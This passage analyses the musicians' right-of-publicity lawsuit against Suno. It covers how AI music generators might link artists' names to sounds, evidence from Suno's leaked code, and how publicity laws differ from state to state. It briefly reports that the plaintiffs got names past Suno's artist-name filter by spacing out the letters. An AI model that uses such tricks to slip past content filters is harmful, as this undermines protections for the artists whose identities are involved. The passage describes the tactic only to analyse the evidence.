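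Choosing how detailed to make the description is the hard part. "Chicago blues" is clearly a genre, but a long enough description of a voice, a guitar tone and a way of phrasing would describe Guy himself without naming him. The testers would therefore need several descriptions of increasing detail. Suno's account would look right if Guy's name worked no better than two or three ordinary tags. If it took a full paragraph to match the name, the name would be supplying information that few people would call a genre.

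The Duran Duran example in Suno's motion to dismiss suggests an even simpler version of this test. If the audio model receives only the three style tags, listeners should be unable to distinguish songs prompted with the band's name from songs prompted with the tags.

The testers could judge the descriptions and covers separately by asking people to name the musician from just one of them. Many people would probably recognize Michael Jackson from the white glove and the moonwalk, but few would recognize Isbell from a paper bell.

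Outsiders can run such tests on v6 today, but only Suno could run them on the retired models. The company may also have records of what its software passed to the audio model after a user typed a name. If the case gets far enough that the two sides must exchange evidence, those records could show what the software did with the name "Jason Isbell" more directly than any panel of listeners could.

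## How a music generator could link a name to a sound

Suno's internal records matter because the company has published little about how its software works. In the *Class Action Complaint*, the plaintiffs describe how engineers usually build such systems, but admit that Suno's exact steps are "not completely discernible from public information". In their account, Suno collected recordings and text about them, compressed the sound into numerical codes, and trained a model to predict such codes from text. When a user types a prompt, the model predicts new codes, and another program turns them into sound.

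The plaintiffs conclude that Suno's audio model learned musicians' names together with their sound. But most of their test results would look the same if a language model had turned each name into a description of the music and passed only that description to the audio model.

### From recordings to codes

Data collection is the best-documented part of the process. Suno has admitted in court that it trained on tens of millions of recordings, according to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius*. The plaintiffs allege that Suno also collected metadata, such as each recording's performer, album and genre. They point out that metadata helps to identify files and remove duplicates as well as to train a model. Suno could therefore have used Isbell's name to find duplicate downloads of a song without including the name in the model's training text.

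Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman* that the company gave its model no information about the 12 notes of Western music and started from the sound wave itself, sampled 48,000 times a second. At that rate, an eight-minute song contains about 23 million samples per channel, far too many for most models to predict one by one.

A neural codec makes the task manageable by compressing the audio. Its encoder turns a short stretch of audio into a list of numbers, its quantizer replaces that list with a few codes, and its decoder turns the codes back into audio. Training adjusts the codec to reduce the difference between the original recordings and the reconstructed ones.

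The plaintiffs explain the quantizer by describing a grain of salt on a chessboard. Naming a square, such as c6, locates the grain in one of 64 positions. If each square contains a smaller chessboard, naming a square on that board locates the grain more precisely, and so on for each smaller board. A sequence of four squares, such as c6-f2-e3-g6, picks out one of 64 × 64 × 64 × 64 = 16,777,216 positions. On a board 40 centimetres wide, each of these would be about a tenth of a millimetre across, smaller than a typical grain of salt.

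Engineers call this method residual vector quantization. In a real codec, each later choice corrects the error left by the earlier ones rather than picking a smaller square. Suppose a codec has to store 13.4 and its first list of options is 0, 10, 20 and 30. It picks 10, which leaves 3.4. From a second list of −4, −1, 1 and 4 it picks 4, which overshoots by 0.6, and a third list might offer a correction of −0.5. The result is 13.5, close to the original. Real codecs do the same with long lists of numbers instead of single numbers, and each set of options is called a codebook. Four codebooks of 64 entries contain only 256 entries in total, but their combinations cover all of the nearly 17 million places.

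The plaintiffs name EnCodec, which researchers at Meta published in 2022, as a comparable codec. Its version for stereo music divides 48,000 samples a second into steps of 320, which gives 150 steps a second. At the highest quality, each step uses one entry from each of 16 codebooks. Each codebook has 1,024 entries, so each choice takes 10 bits. The total is 150 × 16 × 10 = 24,000 bits a second, which matches EnCodec's published top rate. Uncompressed 16-bit stereo sound needs 64 times as much.

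The table compares this with two smaller set-ups, both released in 2023. Suno's Bark generates speech and other sounds, and Meta's MusicGen generates music.

| Codec | Steps per second | Codes per step | Options per code | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec for 48 kHz stereo, top quality | 150 | 16 | 1,024 | 24,000 |
| EnCodec for 24 kHz sound, as used in Bark | 75 | 8 | 1,024 | 6,000 |
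| MusicGen's codec | 50 | 4 | 2,048 | 2,200 |

The plaintiffs write that the codec reduces 48,000 measurements a second to "just 150". That figure is EnCodec's, and they acknowledge that the details of Suno's codec aren't public. It makes the compression sound greater than it is, because each of the 150 steps can contain 16 codes, for a total of 2,400 codes a second.

Two of their other statements about codecs are doubtful. They say that the codec captures a song's verses, bridge and chorus, but EnCodec's 48 kHz version processes music in pieces of about one second, so it can't recognise a chorus. They also say that the codes can express only sounds in the training set, but people build codecs to compress new recordings. A codec can encode Isbell's voice without using his name, whether or not he was in the training data.

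### From text to a song

The model that could connect a name with a voice comes next. The plaintiffs describe it as an autoregressive transformer, a model of the same general type as the ones behind chatbots. It predicts one token (here, one code) at a time, taking into account the tokens so far and a text. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of a song, the model calculates:

P(song | text) = P(a₁ | text) × P(a₂ | a₁, text) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂, text) × …

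The text appears in every term, so a single word can influence every part of the song. When the model has produced enough tokens, the codec's decoder turns them into sound.

To learn how words relate to sounds, the model needs many recordings paired with text. The plaintiffs say that Suno took the text either from the metadata it had scraped or from a separate AI model that generates descriptions of recordings. Scraped metadata would often include the performer's name, while an automatic description might contain only "male vocals, acoustic guitar, slow country ballad". The plaintiffs' account therefore leaves open the possibility that the audio model was trained without the performers' names.

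Bark makes the general outline plausible for Suno. It uses a chain of transformers to predict EnCodec tokens from text, and EnCodec's decoder to turn the tokens into sound. But Suno released Bark two years before v4.5, the oldest model in the lawsuit, and may have replaced every part of that design since. Some other music generators, such as Stable Audio, gradually turn random noise into music instead of predicting a sequence of tokens. So it is an informed guess that the models in the lawsuit use a codec and a transformer.

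### How much of a singer survives

Suno's audio models very likely keep some trace of individual voices, whatever their exact design. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft presented VALL-E, a speech generator built on EnCodec tokens. Given a three-second recording of a person who was not in its training data, VALL-E could produce new sentences in a similar voice. The researchers said that the first codebooks capture who is speaking and the later ones add fine acoustic detail. The plaintiffs instead place the subtle features of a singer's voice in the last and most detailed codebooks. The researchers' account is better for the plaintiffs' case because it implies that even a codec with few codebooks could preserve much of what makes a voice recognisable.

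Voices are easier to identify in speech than in singing, because a band usually plays along with the singer. But there is some evidence that a music generator can also distinguish singers. A 2023 paper by Yizhi Li and colleagues on a model called MERT included results for Jukebox, a music generator that OpenAI published in 2020. The test used recordings of 20 singers performing without accompaniment. A simple classifier that received only the numbers Jukebox computed internally from each recording identified the right singer more than 80% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

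The plaintiffs note that users can record or upload a sample of their voice, which Suno uses to influence how the generated songs sound. Suno's system can evidently carry some features of a real voice from a recording into new music.

None of this shows that typing a name is enough to retrieve a voice. VALL-E and Suno's voice feature both start from a recording of the person. The classifier in the MERT paper needed labelled examples of each of the 20 singers to tell them apart, so it learned the link between voices and labels from its own training, not from Jukebox. A model can therefore represent the differences between thousands of singers without having learned any of their names.

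Whether such internal numbers are voiceprints under Illinois law is a separate question. Suno made a related argument in Germany, where GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued it over copyright. According to CMS, Suno argued that its model contains only mathematical patterns derived from the training data, not the data itself. The Munich court largely ruled for GEMA on 31 July 2026. Even if Suno's argument is correct, it wouldn't answer Isbell's claims, because a learned link between his name and his sound would itself be a mathematical pattern.

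### Learning the name or rewriting the prompt

Suno's audio model could have learned to link Isbell's name to his sound by training on many of his recordings with his name in the accompanying text. Training would adjust the model's internal numbers until the name made the tokens of his voice, guitar and phrasing more likely. If a user later typed "Jason Isbell" and Suno passed the name to the model, each prediction would shift towards the sounds that came with the name in training.

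OpenAI's Jukebox shows that a music generator can link a name to a sound. OpenAI trained it on 1.2 million songs labeled by artist and genre. People could request a song in the style of Frank Sinatra, for example, and get a rough imitation of a crooner. OpenAI added the artist labels on purpose, which Suno says it avoided doing.

Prompt rewriting doesn't require such labels. A user types "Jason Isbell", and a language model trained on text about him writes something like "contemporary Americana singer-songwriter with fingerpicked acoustic guitar", which is how Suno described its song for him. Only that description goes to the audio model. The language model may have learned the facts from encyclopedias, reviews and interviews without processing any of his music. The audio model may have learned what "Americana" and "fingerpicked" sound like from the music of thousands of musicians.

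*Rolling Stone* reported in March 2024 that Suno relied on OpenAI's ChatGPT for lyrics and song titles, while its own model made the music. If Suno still used an outside language model for the versions in the lawsuit, some of the product's information about Isbell would have come from another company's training. That would weaken the plaintiffs' claim that Suno built this information into its own model, though Suno would still have chosen to connect the two models.

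Prompt rewriting could also produce a close imitation. Suno's description of its song for Tom Waits fits few other singers. If Suno trained its audio model on his songs with automatic descriptions like this one, the same words in a prompt could steer the model close to his voice, even if his name never appeared in the training text. Isbell's description fits hundreds of singers, so the model would have many more voices to draw on. If Suno rewrites prompts, then, singers with unusual voices should be easier to imitate than singers whose voices are typical of their genre.

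### "Nothing but the name went in"

The plaintiffs attribute the resemblances to Suno's design, arguing that "nothing but the name went in". This is convincing as a description of what the user contributed. A person who types only a two-word name hasn't asked for a fiddle, a trombone or a growl, so Suno can't easily blame the user for them.

However, the argument doesn't show what the audio model received. Suno's software could have replaced the name with a description before passing the prompt to that model. The right genre and instruments in the song would then show only that some part of Suno's system had information about the musician. The plaintiffs go further and say the tests prove that the identities are "stored inside Suno's model in functional, accessible, name-indexed form". But if the software rewrites prompts, a language model would link names to descriptions, and the audio model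 could produce the matching sounds without storing anything under a musician's name.

Some details in the plaintiffs' tests suggest that a language model was involved. The altered names that got past the filter had a space between each letter. Music services don't list Héctor Lavoe as "H e c t o r L a v o e", so that spelling would rarely if ever have appeared next to his recordings in an audio model's training data. Suno still titled the song "Hector Lavoe", and it begins with a man shouting the name. Some part of the system had put the letters back together, which language models can do easily.

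In a similar test, the plaintiffs typed the rapper Common's real name, Lonnie Rashid Lynn, and still got songs in his style. Album listings normally call him "Common", while any biography gives both names. His real name does appear in songwriting credits, so the link could also have come from metadata, but the simpler explanation is that a language model made it.

Suno's descriptions of its songs may be evidence too. The one for Buddy Guy specifies a "slow shuffle groove around 74 [beats per minute]", and one for Mavis Staples describes what should happen in the verse, before the chorus and in the chorus. Both read like instructions to a band. They may be exactly what the audio model received if Suno's software wrote them before generating the music, but if it wrote them afterwards, they are only captions and give little evidence of how the name affected the sound.

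Suno may also have passed both the name and a description to the audio model, which could then have used the name, ignored it or relied mostly on the description. The published songs don't show which of these happened, because a suitable blues song would be expected in each case.

The difference between the two explanations matters little for most of the claims, which are about Suno using the musicians' names to make its product work. A language model that recognises "Jason Isbell" and writes a matching description is still using his name in that way. Prompt rewriting would do more to weaken the claims that Suno extracted each singer's voice and stored it under the singer's name.

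### Suno's statements and the leaked code

Suno described prompt rewriting in public before the musicians sued. Shulman (2026), in *How We're Building the Future of Music Responsibly*, wrote on 6 August that when a prompt mentions an artist, "we remove the artist's name and redirect the request toward descriptive musical characteristics". Klein reports that the November motion describes a band's name becoming three style tags. Suno's lawyers therefore did not devise this account in response to the lawsuit. But the plaintiffs' names often passed the filter with no notice of a replacement, and Suno would have to show that it also rewrote names its filter missed.

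Shulman also wrote that Suno "intentionally chose not to use artist names in our training metadata". This is a broader claim than the spokesperson's statement in July that Suno doesn't use names "as a category" of such metadata. The July statement could be true even if a model learned names from other text. Song titles, playlist names, free-form descriptions and lyrics often mention artists. Some performers also sing or shout their own names, as Jason Derulo famously does. A model trained on his songs with their lyrics could learn how his name sounds in his own voice, without a label that identified him as the artist.

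The July spokesperson was responding to a leak. A hacker had broken into Suno and given source code and other data to 404 Media, which published its report on 15 July 2026. The code appeared to date from 2023 and 2024. Its comments listed these collections of audio:

| Collection | Hours |
|---|---|
| ytm_tagged | 152,162 |
| youtube_music | 113,879 |
| pond5_music | 62,117 |
| imslp | 19,514 |
| genius_hq | 17,615 |
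| deezer | 12,287 |
| jamendo | 3,726 |
| Freesound | 410 |
| musescore_lyrics | 103 |

The total is 381,813 hours, or about 44 years of audio, though the collections may overlap. A file for the YouTube Music collection lists 2,013,545 clips. If that count and the 113,879 hours refer to the same version of the collection, the average clip lasted about three minutes and 24 seconds, which suggests the clips are whole songs rather than excerpts. At that length, the listed collections together would contain fewer than seven million recordings. Suno has admitted to training on tens of millions, so the list probably covers only part of its training data.

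The leaked code also searched YouTube for a cappella versions of songs to get clean vocals, according to The Next Web's *A hack just showed how Suno’s AI music was really built*. It gathered material from 420,000 podcasts too, with a target of about a million hours of speech. Suno evidently wanted its models to learn human voices well, and unaccompanied singing would help a model learn details of a voice that a band normally covers up. But any company that builds a singing model needs good examples of singing, so collecting clean vocals doesn't show that Suno wanted to know whose voices they were.

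The leak provides at most suggestive evidence about names. Bandwagon's *Suno hack reveals YouTube Music, Deezer & Genius were scraped* says that the code collected metadata as well as music, which supports the allegation that Suno had musicians' names. Suno could hardly have avoided getting them when it downloaded songs from services that display them. The most interesting clue is the label "ytm_tagged", which presumably refers to YouTube Music recordings with tags. The tags could be artists' names, but they could equally be genres and moods, and the reported comments don't show which.

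The code is also older than the models in the lawsuit. Suno could have trained an early model with names and removed them later, or started without names and added them. The leak shows what kind of material Suno had collected before v4.5 and its successors, but the company's statements are the only direct evidence of whether those models' labels included names. Suno has an obvious interest in the answer, and nobody outside the company has been able to check its statements.

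### What Suno's records would show

Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, could resolve most of this. The plaintiffs would most need the text that Suno paired with recordings when it trained each model and the log of what its software passed to the audio model when someone typed a name.

| | The audio model received the name | The audio model received only a description |
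|---|---|---|
| **Training text included the name** | The model could have used a learned link between name and sound | A learned link may exist, but this request didn't use it |
| **Training text did not include the name** | The name would probably work little better than an invented one | Prompt rewriting explains the song |

Searching the training text for "Jason Isbell" would be simple, but the search would need to cover titles, tags, descriptions and lyrics as well as any artist field. A model trained on several hundred recordings paired with his name had a good chance of learning the connection, while a single mention among tens of millions of recordings would probably have had no effect. Each model needs its own search because Suno may have used different text for each.

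Checking the logs could settle the question for individual songs. The plaintiffs' exhibits include a link to each song they generated, so Suno should be able to find the matching entries if it kept them. An entry containing only words like "contemporary Americana singer-songwriter" would support Suno's account of that song. If the entry contained Isbell's name, Suno would have to explain why it told the court that users can't prompt the model with names.

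Experts could also test the audio models with the rewriting software switched off. They would give v5 only the name "Jason Isbell" and compare the results with those for an invented name. If the real name reliably produced songs closer to his own, the model must have learned to link the name to his sound, whether or not Suno intended it. This test would work only if Suno has kept copies of the retired models.

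This evidence may come out first in another case. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artists proposed class action against Suno*, the judge in *Justice v. Suno* allowed claims about AI outputs and stream-ripping (copying music from streaming services) to proceed to discovery. The artists in that case have more reason to ask which recordings Suno copied and how it used them than what happened to a musician's name after a user typed it. Isbell and the other plaintiffs would probably have to request those logs themselves.

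## The right of publicity and how it differs between states

The musicians can win only under a law that gives them rights over their identities, and 16 of their 17 counts rely on the right of publicity. Mehta, in *Jason Isbell Sues Suno, Claiming AI Music Platform Exploits Musicians’ Identities*, describes this right as protection against the unauthorised commercial use of a person's name, image, likeness, voice or other identifying parts of their persona. There is no federal right of publicity, but most states recognise one, as Chauvet and Jarquin (2024) explain in *How Suit Over an AI George Carlin May Lead to Legislation*.

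The plaintiffs therefore rely on the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. All 15 protect a musician's name. They differ in how they treat voices, imitations, fame and death, so a musician's claim may depend heavily on where he or she lives.

### From a flour poster to baseball cards

The right of publicity grew out of a case about Abigail Roberson, an unknown teenager from Rochester, New York. Around 1900 a flour company printed some 25,000 advertising posters with her portrait without asking her. People she knew recognised her, and she said the humiliation made her ill. She sued for $15,000. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three. It found no right to privacy in earlier law and feared that creating one would lead to a flood of lawsuits.

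The decision was so unpopular that a year later, in 1903, New York's legislature banned the use of a living person's name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade without written consent. The statute is still in force and now also covers likeness and voice, and Isbell and the others are suing under it. In 1905, Georgia's highest court recognised a right to privacy without any statute, after an insurance company used a photograph of an artist in an advertisement. American law on the subject has been a mix of statutes and court decisions ever since.

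These early laws protected people who wanted to be left alone, but were less useful to people who wanted publicity and expected to be paid for it. This problem came up in a 1953 case between two chewing gum companies over baseball cards. Haelan Laboratories had paid players for the exclusive use of their photographs, and its rival Topps then signed some of the same players. Topps argued that the players' only right was privacy, which they couldn't transfer, so Haelan had bought nothing except their promise not to sue. A federal appeals court disagreed. Judge Jerome Frank wrote that people also have a right in the publicity value of their photographs, which he called the right of publicity, and that they can grant it to one company exclusively.

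The privacy interest is personal. Roberson's injury was humiliation, so it didn't matter that she was unknown, and a claim like hers would traditionally have ended with her death. The publicity interest is closer to property. Its owner can license it and, in many states, leave it to heirs, and a court can measure the harm by what a licence would have cost. The musicians suing Suno assert both interests. They object to losing endorsement income, which concerns property, and to losing control over what people associate with them, which is closer to Roberson's injury.

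The plaintiffs call New York "the birthplace of American publicity rights" because of its 1903 statute, which is only partly right because the statute protected privacy. In 1984, New York's highest court held that the state had no separate, judge-made right of publicity, even though *Haelan* had been decided under New York law. Living musicians there still depend on the statute, and the state gave no such protection to the dead until 2021.

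### What a plaintiff has to prove

The details vary, but a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant used the plaintiff's identity, without consent, for a commercial purpose, and that this caused an injury. Some laws drop or merge one of these elements. According to the plaintiffs' *Class Action Complaint*, for example, Illinois requires all of them except injury, while California requires injury and asks whether the defendant gained an advantage, "commercially or otherwise".

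In Isbell's case, the prompt contained only his name, and Suno returned "Paper Bell" with a description that suits him. He says he never consented. Suno sells subscriptions to the service that produced the song, which connects the use with commerce, although the two sides disagree about what counts as a commercial purpose. The plaintiffs state their losses in general terms for the whole group, so Isbell would still need evidence of his own injury.

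It is hard to say whether Suno "used" Isbell's name at all. The flour company printed Roberson's face on a poster, and Topps printed players' pictures on cards. In Isbell's case, a user typed his name, and Suno's software responded without necessarily showing it to anyone else. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that merely mentioning someone's name does not appropriate its value.

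A Wisconsin appeals court considered a similar problem in 2013. A law firm had paid search engines to show its advertisement whenever someone searched for the names of two lawyers at a rival firm. The court decided that this was not a "use" of their names under Wisconsin's privacy statute, because the names triggered the advertisement but did not appear in it. Suno could similarly argue that a name typed into a prompt does not appear in the song it generates.

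Wisconsin law isn't part of this case, though, and the facts differ in an important way. The search engine used the lawyers' names to decide where to place an advertisement that the firm had already written, whereas Suno's software allegedly used Isbell's name to decide what the product itself would be. If the name produced the country twang and fingerpicked guitar, Suno got more from it than the firm, which got only a place in the search results. Suno also titled songs "Guy Forsyth" and "Ed Calle", and this visible use of names makes the defence harder to argue.

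### Fifteen versions of the right

The table relies mainly on the plaintiffs' descriptions of the laws, which tend to interpret them broadly. The entries for California, Georgia, Michigan and New Jersey are less certain because the plaintiffs rely on court decisions rather than a statute for those states. "Commercial value" means that the person's identity must already have market value.

| Jurisdiction | What the law protects | Commercial value required? | Protection after death |
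|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Any attribute that identifies the person, including voice | No | 50 years |
| Pennsylvania | Any identifying attribute, or a substantially similar imitation | Yes | 30 years |
| Puerto Rico | Name, voice and any other identifying attribute | No | 25 years |
| California | Any aspect of identity by which the public recognises the person | No | None under the judge-made law used here |
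| Michigan | Identity, including a catchphrase | Unsettled | Probably, for an unsettled time |
| New Jersey | Name, likeness and other identifying characteristics | No | Yes, for an unsettled time |
| Washington | Name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, including mannerisms | Only for the longer term after death | 10 or 75 years |
| Hawaii | Name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness | Apparently not | 70 years |
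| Ohio | Name, voice, signature, image, likeness and distinctive appearance | Yes | 60 years |
| Tennessee | Name, photograph, likeness and real or simulated voice | Not under the statute | 10 years, longer if commercial use continues |
| New York | Name, portrait, picture, likeness and voice | Only for the dead | 40 years, for deaths since 29 May 2021 |
| Texas | Name and likeness; for the dead, also voice, signature and photograph | Yes | 50 years |
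| Florida | Name, portrait, photograph and other likeness | No | 40 years |
| Georgia | Name and likeness | No | Yes, for an unsettled time |
| Massachusetts | Name, portrait and picture | No | Not in the statute |

Illinois has one of the broadest definitions of identity. Its statute covers anything that identifies a person "to an ordinary, reasonable viewer or listener", and the attributes it lists, such as name, voice and photograph, are only examples. A musician could therefore argue that a way of playing the saxophone or the accordion is part of his identity, if listeners recognise him by it. That argument would help Eduardo Calle, but he lives in Florida, where the statute lists only names, pictures and "other likeness".

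The Illinois law also allows people to portray, describe or impersonate someone in a musical work, as long as the work isn't itself an advertisement. This exemption could hurt the plaintiffs, because Suno could argue that every song it generates is a musical work. The plaintiffs would answer that they object to a service that sells access to their names, not to any one song. Since January 2025, the law has also covered unauthorised digital replicas, but the plaintiffs' Illinois count relies on the general definition of identity.

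Pennsylvania's statute is unusual because it expressly covers "a substantially similar imitation" of a voice or other attribute. In other states, a plaintiff may first have to persuade the judge that protection for a voice extends to imitations, a question that has mostly come up in cases about sound-alike singers. In Pennsylvania, the plaintiffs would not have to make that argument, but they would have to show that the imitation is similar enough, and their evidence of vocal resemblance is much weaker than their evidence that Suno responds to names.

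Massachusetts has a narrower statute, which covers the use of a name, portrait or picture for advertising or trade and doesn't mention voices. Although the case is in Boston, Massachusetts law doesn't necessarily govern every claim, because federal judges regularly apply the laws of other states. Kelley could dismiss a Massachusetts musician's claim over a voice and still let an Illinois musician's claim over the same kind of song go ahead.

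Because of these differences, a claim based on musicians' names can succeed in more states than one based on their voices. The plaintiffs accuse Suno of running a service that responds to musicians' names and of extracting musicians' identifying attributes from recordings to train its models, and they say either is enough for liability. The first allegation involves names, which all 15 laws protect. The second depends on timbre, phrasing and other attributes of sound, which fit the Illinois definition far better than "name, portrait or picture". Even in New York, where the statute lists voice, the plaintiffs' count for living musicians refers to their "names and likenesses".

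### Fame, residence and death

The plaintiffs say that the right of publicity laws in Illinois, California, Pennsylvania, Washington, New Jersey, Michigan, Hawaii and Puerto Rico are materially the same, so the same evidence could decide liability under all of them. The other seven states have extra requirements. For example, Florida requires that the defendant used the identity to directly promote something, and Ohio and Texas require that the identity have commercial value.

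All four original plaintiffs live in states from the second group, so when they sued, none of them lived in the states with the simplest laws in their complaint. The 16 musicians who joined in November answered Suno's objection about residence and gave the case plaintiffs from the states whose laws suit it best.

The plaintiffs say that none of the laws in the first group requires an identity to have commercial value before the right exists. That is doubtful for Pennsylvania, because the statute they quote in that count protects a person "whose name or likeness has commercial value". Suno will presumably point this out. If the judge agrees that the plaintiffs must separately prove the value of each musician's identity, Pennsylvania belongs with Ohio and Texas.

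This requirement matters most for lesser-known musicians such as Guy Forsyth, who lives in Texas. He doesn't need to be a star, but he must show that his name has value to someone who wants to sell music. A history of paid concerts and album sales under that name should help. He wouldn't have this problem in Georgia, where the state's highest court said in 1982 that private citizens, as well as entertainers, have the right of publicity. The case concerned plastic busts of Martin Luther King Jr., and the court also decided that the right survives death.

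The plaintiffs' Illinois and Pennsylvania groups include only living musicians who reside in those states. New York's statute, however, applies to a name used "within" the state, and the plaintiffs define their New York group to include any living musician whose name Suno accepts there, so Isbell, a Tennessean, could be a member. They define the Puerto Rico group in the same way.

Under most of the laws, heirs' rights depend on where the musician lived at death. Sam Moore and Willie Colón died so recently that all the fixed terms in the table would still be running for both of them. If their widows have difficulty, it will be in choosing the right state and proving that they hold the rights. The plaintiffs also count dead musicians as members of the Massachusetts group, but the Massachusetts statute has no provision for heirs, so the plaintiffs would need the judge to find a right for heirs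 elsewhere in the state's law.

### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee, Isbell's home state, has the best-known American law on imitated voices. The state passed its first publicity statute, which covered names, photographs and likenesses, in 1984, after a federal appeals court held that Elvis Presley's right of publicity ended when he died. In March 2024 Tennessee's legislators unanimously voted to expand the statute with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act, or ELVIS Act, largely in response to AI. The act took effect on 1 July 2024, ten months before Suno released v4.5, so all the models in the lawsuit are recent enough for it to apply.

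The Act added voice to the list and defined it broadly. A sound counts as someone's voice if people can readily identify it and attribute it to that person, whether it is real or simulated. Suno therefore can't avoid liability under the Act by showing that the singer on a track is synthetic. But the resemblance must be strong enough for people to recognise a particular person, not just a type of singer.

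A person or company can now be liable in three ways:

1. Knowingly using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness to advertise or sell something without consent.
2. Making someone's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the person didn't authorise it.
3. Making available a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation.

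The first rule suits Isbell best because it includes names. He would have to show that Suno knowingly used his name to sell its service. The second rule does not require an advertisement, but it covers only voices and likenesses, so "Paper Bell" would have to sound recognisably like him.

The third rule was written with AI companies in mind. For example, someone might sell an app called "Sing as Isbell", trained on his vocals, that turns any recording into an imitation of him. Because the app has hardly any other use, its maker would be liable even if customers made every song. Before 2024, a musician would have had to argue that the maker was responsible for what its customers did.

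Suno is a much less obvious target. Its users can ask for a lullaby or a jingle without mentioning any musician. Even if Suno's models can imitate thousands of singers, doing so may be a minor use of the service. The word "primary" is meant to separate tools made for imitation from tools that can also be used for it. Copyright law makes a similar distinction for video recorders, whose makers aren't liable merely because some buyers copy films illegally.

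The plaintiffs could reply that the feature that responds to names is a separate tool whose main function is to evoke the person named. But Suno doesn't offer that feature separately. Tennessee's third rule, unlike its first, also doesn't include names, so the feature would have to produce a recognisable voice or likeness, and most of the published outputs are better evidence that it imitates a genre. The plaintiffs could also point to Suno's marketing, since they allege that it encourages paid partners to advertise its ability to evoke musicians. Such advertisements might show that imitation is one of Suno's purposes. To show that it is the primary one, the plaintiffs would probably need data on how often users enter musicians' names and what share of subscriptions depends on it.

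Suno's name filter shows that the company knew people were entering musicians' names. But Suno can also argue that it blocks or replaces those names because it was trying to prevent imitation, not sell it. That argument is less convincing if the filter is easy to get around.

The plaintiffs seem to recognise that the third rule is hard to apply to Suno. In their Tennessee count, they describe only the general ban on using a name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent. Elsewhere in the complaint, they call the "primary purpose and knowledge requirement" an extra element that would apply to the extent that they rely on the third rule. They can lose on that rule without losing Isbell's claim, because the first two rules don't depend on what Suno's service is mainly for.

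### The proposed federal law

Congress is considering a national version of the right. The Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026. Co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said it would protect everyone from "artists and songwriters to students and everyday Americans" (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

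The vote was unanimous, but a few senators were worried about free speech and thought they could settle the problem before the full Senate voted, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. On 30 September Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked the bill on the Senate floor, as Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) recounts. He and Blackburn have long disagreed about how to regulate AI. The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

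The main benefit for musicians would be a single rule in place of the different state rules in the table. Calle would have the same protection for his voice in Florida as a singer in Illinois, but as a saxophonist he would gain little from it. Online platforms would also have to remove unauthorised AI-generated deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). A musician who found an imitation of her voice on a streaming service could then have it taken down without first suing whoever made it.

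The Act would be less useful in the case against Suno. An earlier version, introduced in 2025, covered only highly realistic replicas that people could readily identify as a particular person's voice or visual likeness. It targeted products and services "primarily designed" to make such replicas of specific people without permission, a test much like Tennessee's third rule. If the 2026 bill keeps that approach, it would not cover a generic blues song that Suno makes from the name "Guy Forsyth". The 2025 version would also have overridden some state laws on digital replicas, but not those already in force at the start of 2025, including the ELVIS Act.

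A new federal right would normally apply only to what companies do after it takes effect, so Isbell and the others would still have to rely on state laws for the songs Suno has already generated from their names.

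## Where imitating a style becomes using a person's identity

No state lets a musician own a style. Anyone may write songs like Isbell's, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to that. To win, they have to show that Suno used something that identifies them personally. They rely on several decisions in which American courts protected performers from imitators. But in the best-known of these, a company deliberately evoked one famous person to sell something, and Suno may not have done that.

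### Name, voice, persona and style

A name is the simplest part of an identity, because "Jason Isbell" refers to the same man whatever music comes with it. A voice is the sound of one person speaking or singing. In California, it may count as part of someone's identity if listeners can identify that person from it alone, according to the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction *CACI No. 1803. Appropriation of Name or Likeness* (2003). A persona is all the traits by which people recognise someone. Michael Jackson's included his voice, a white glove and the moonwalk. A style is a way of making music that other people can adopt, and a genre is a style that many musicians share.

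Persona and style overlap, since people recognise many musicians largely by their style. *Intellectual Property-Performer's Style*, a law-review note from the 1970s, attributed the lack of legal protection for style to the lack of an accurate definition. The *Class Action Complaint* has the same difficulty. The plaintiffs' list of a guitarist's "musical fingerprints" includes vibrato and timing, but also the choice of amplifier, and anyone can buy the same amplifier.

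### Midler and Waits

In 1985 Ford and its advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made 19 television commercials with hits of the 1970s. The agency wanted the original singers and hired soundalikes for the ten songs where it couldn't get them. Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down as soon as he heard it was for a commercial. The agency then hired Ula Hedwig, who had been Midler's backup singer for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Ford had a licence for the song, and the commercial didn't use Midler's name or picture.

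In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), Judge Noonan ruled for a federal appeals court that Midler could sue. She had no claim under California's publicity statute, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's, but she did under the state's judge-made law. "To impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity," he wrote. He limited the ruling to cases where a company deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

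Noonan contrasted Midler with Nancy Sinatra, who had lost a similar case in 1970. Sinatra claimed that the public associated "These Boots Are Made for Walkin'" with her, but Goodyear had paid for the right to use the song. Noonan found more support in a 1962 decision that let the comic actor Bert Lahr sue over an imitation of his voice in a commercial with a cartoon duck. That decision came from the appeals court above Judge Kelley's court in Massachusetts, but it rested on unfair competition, which Isbell and the others don't allege.

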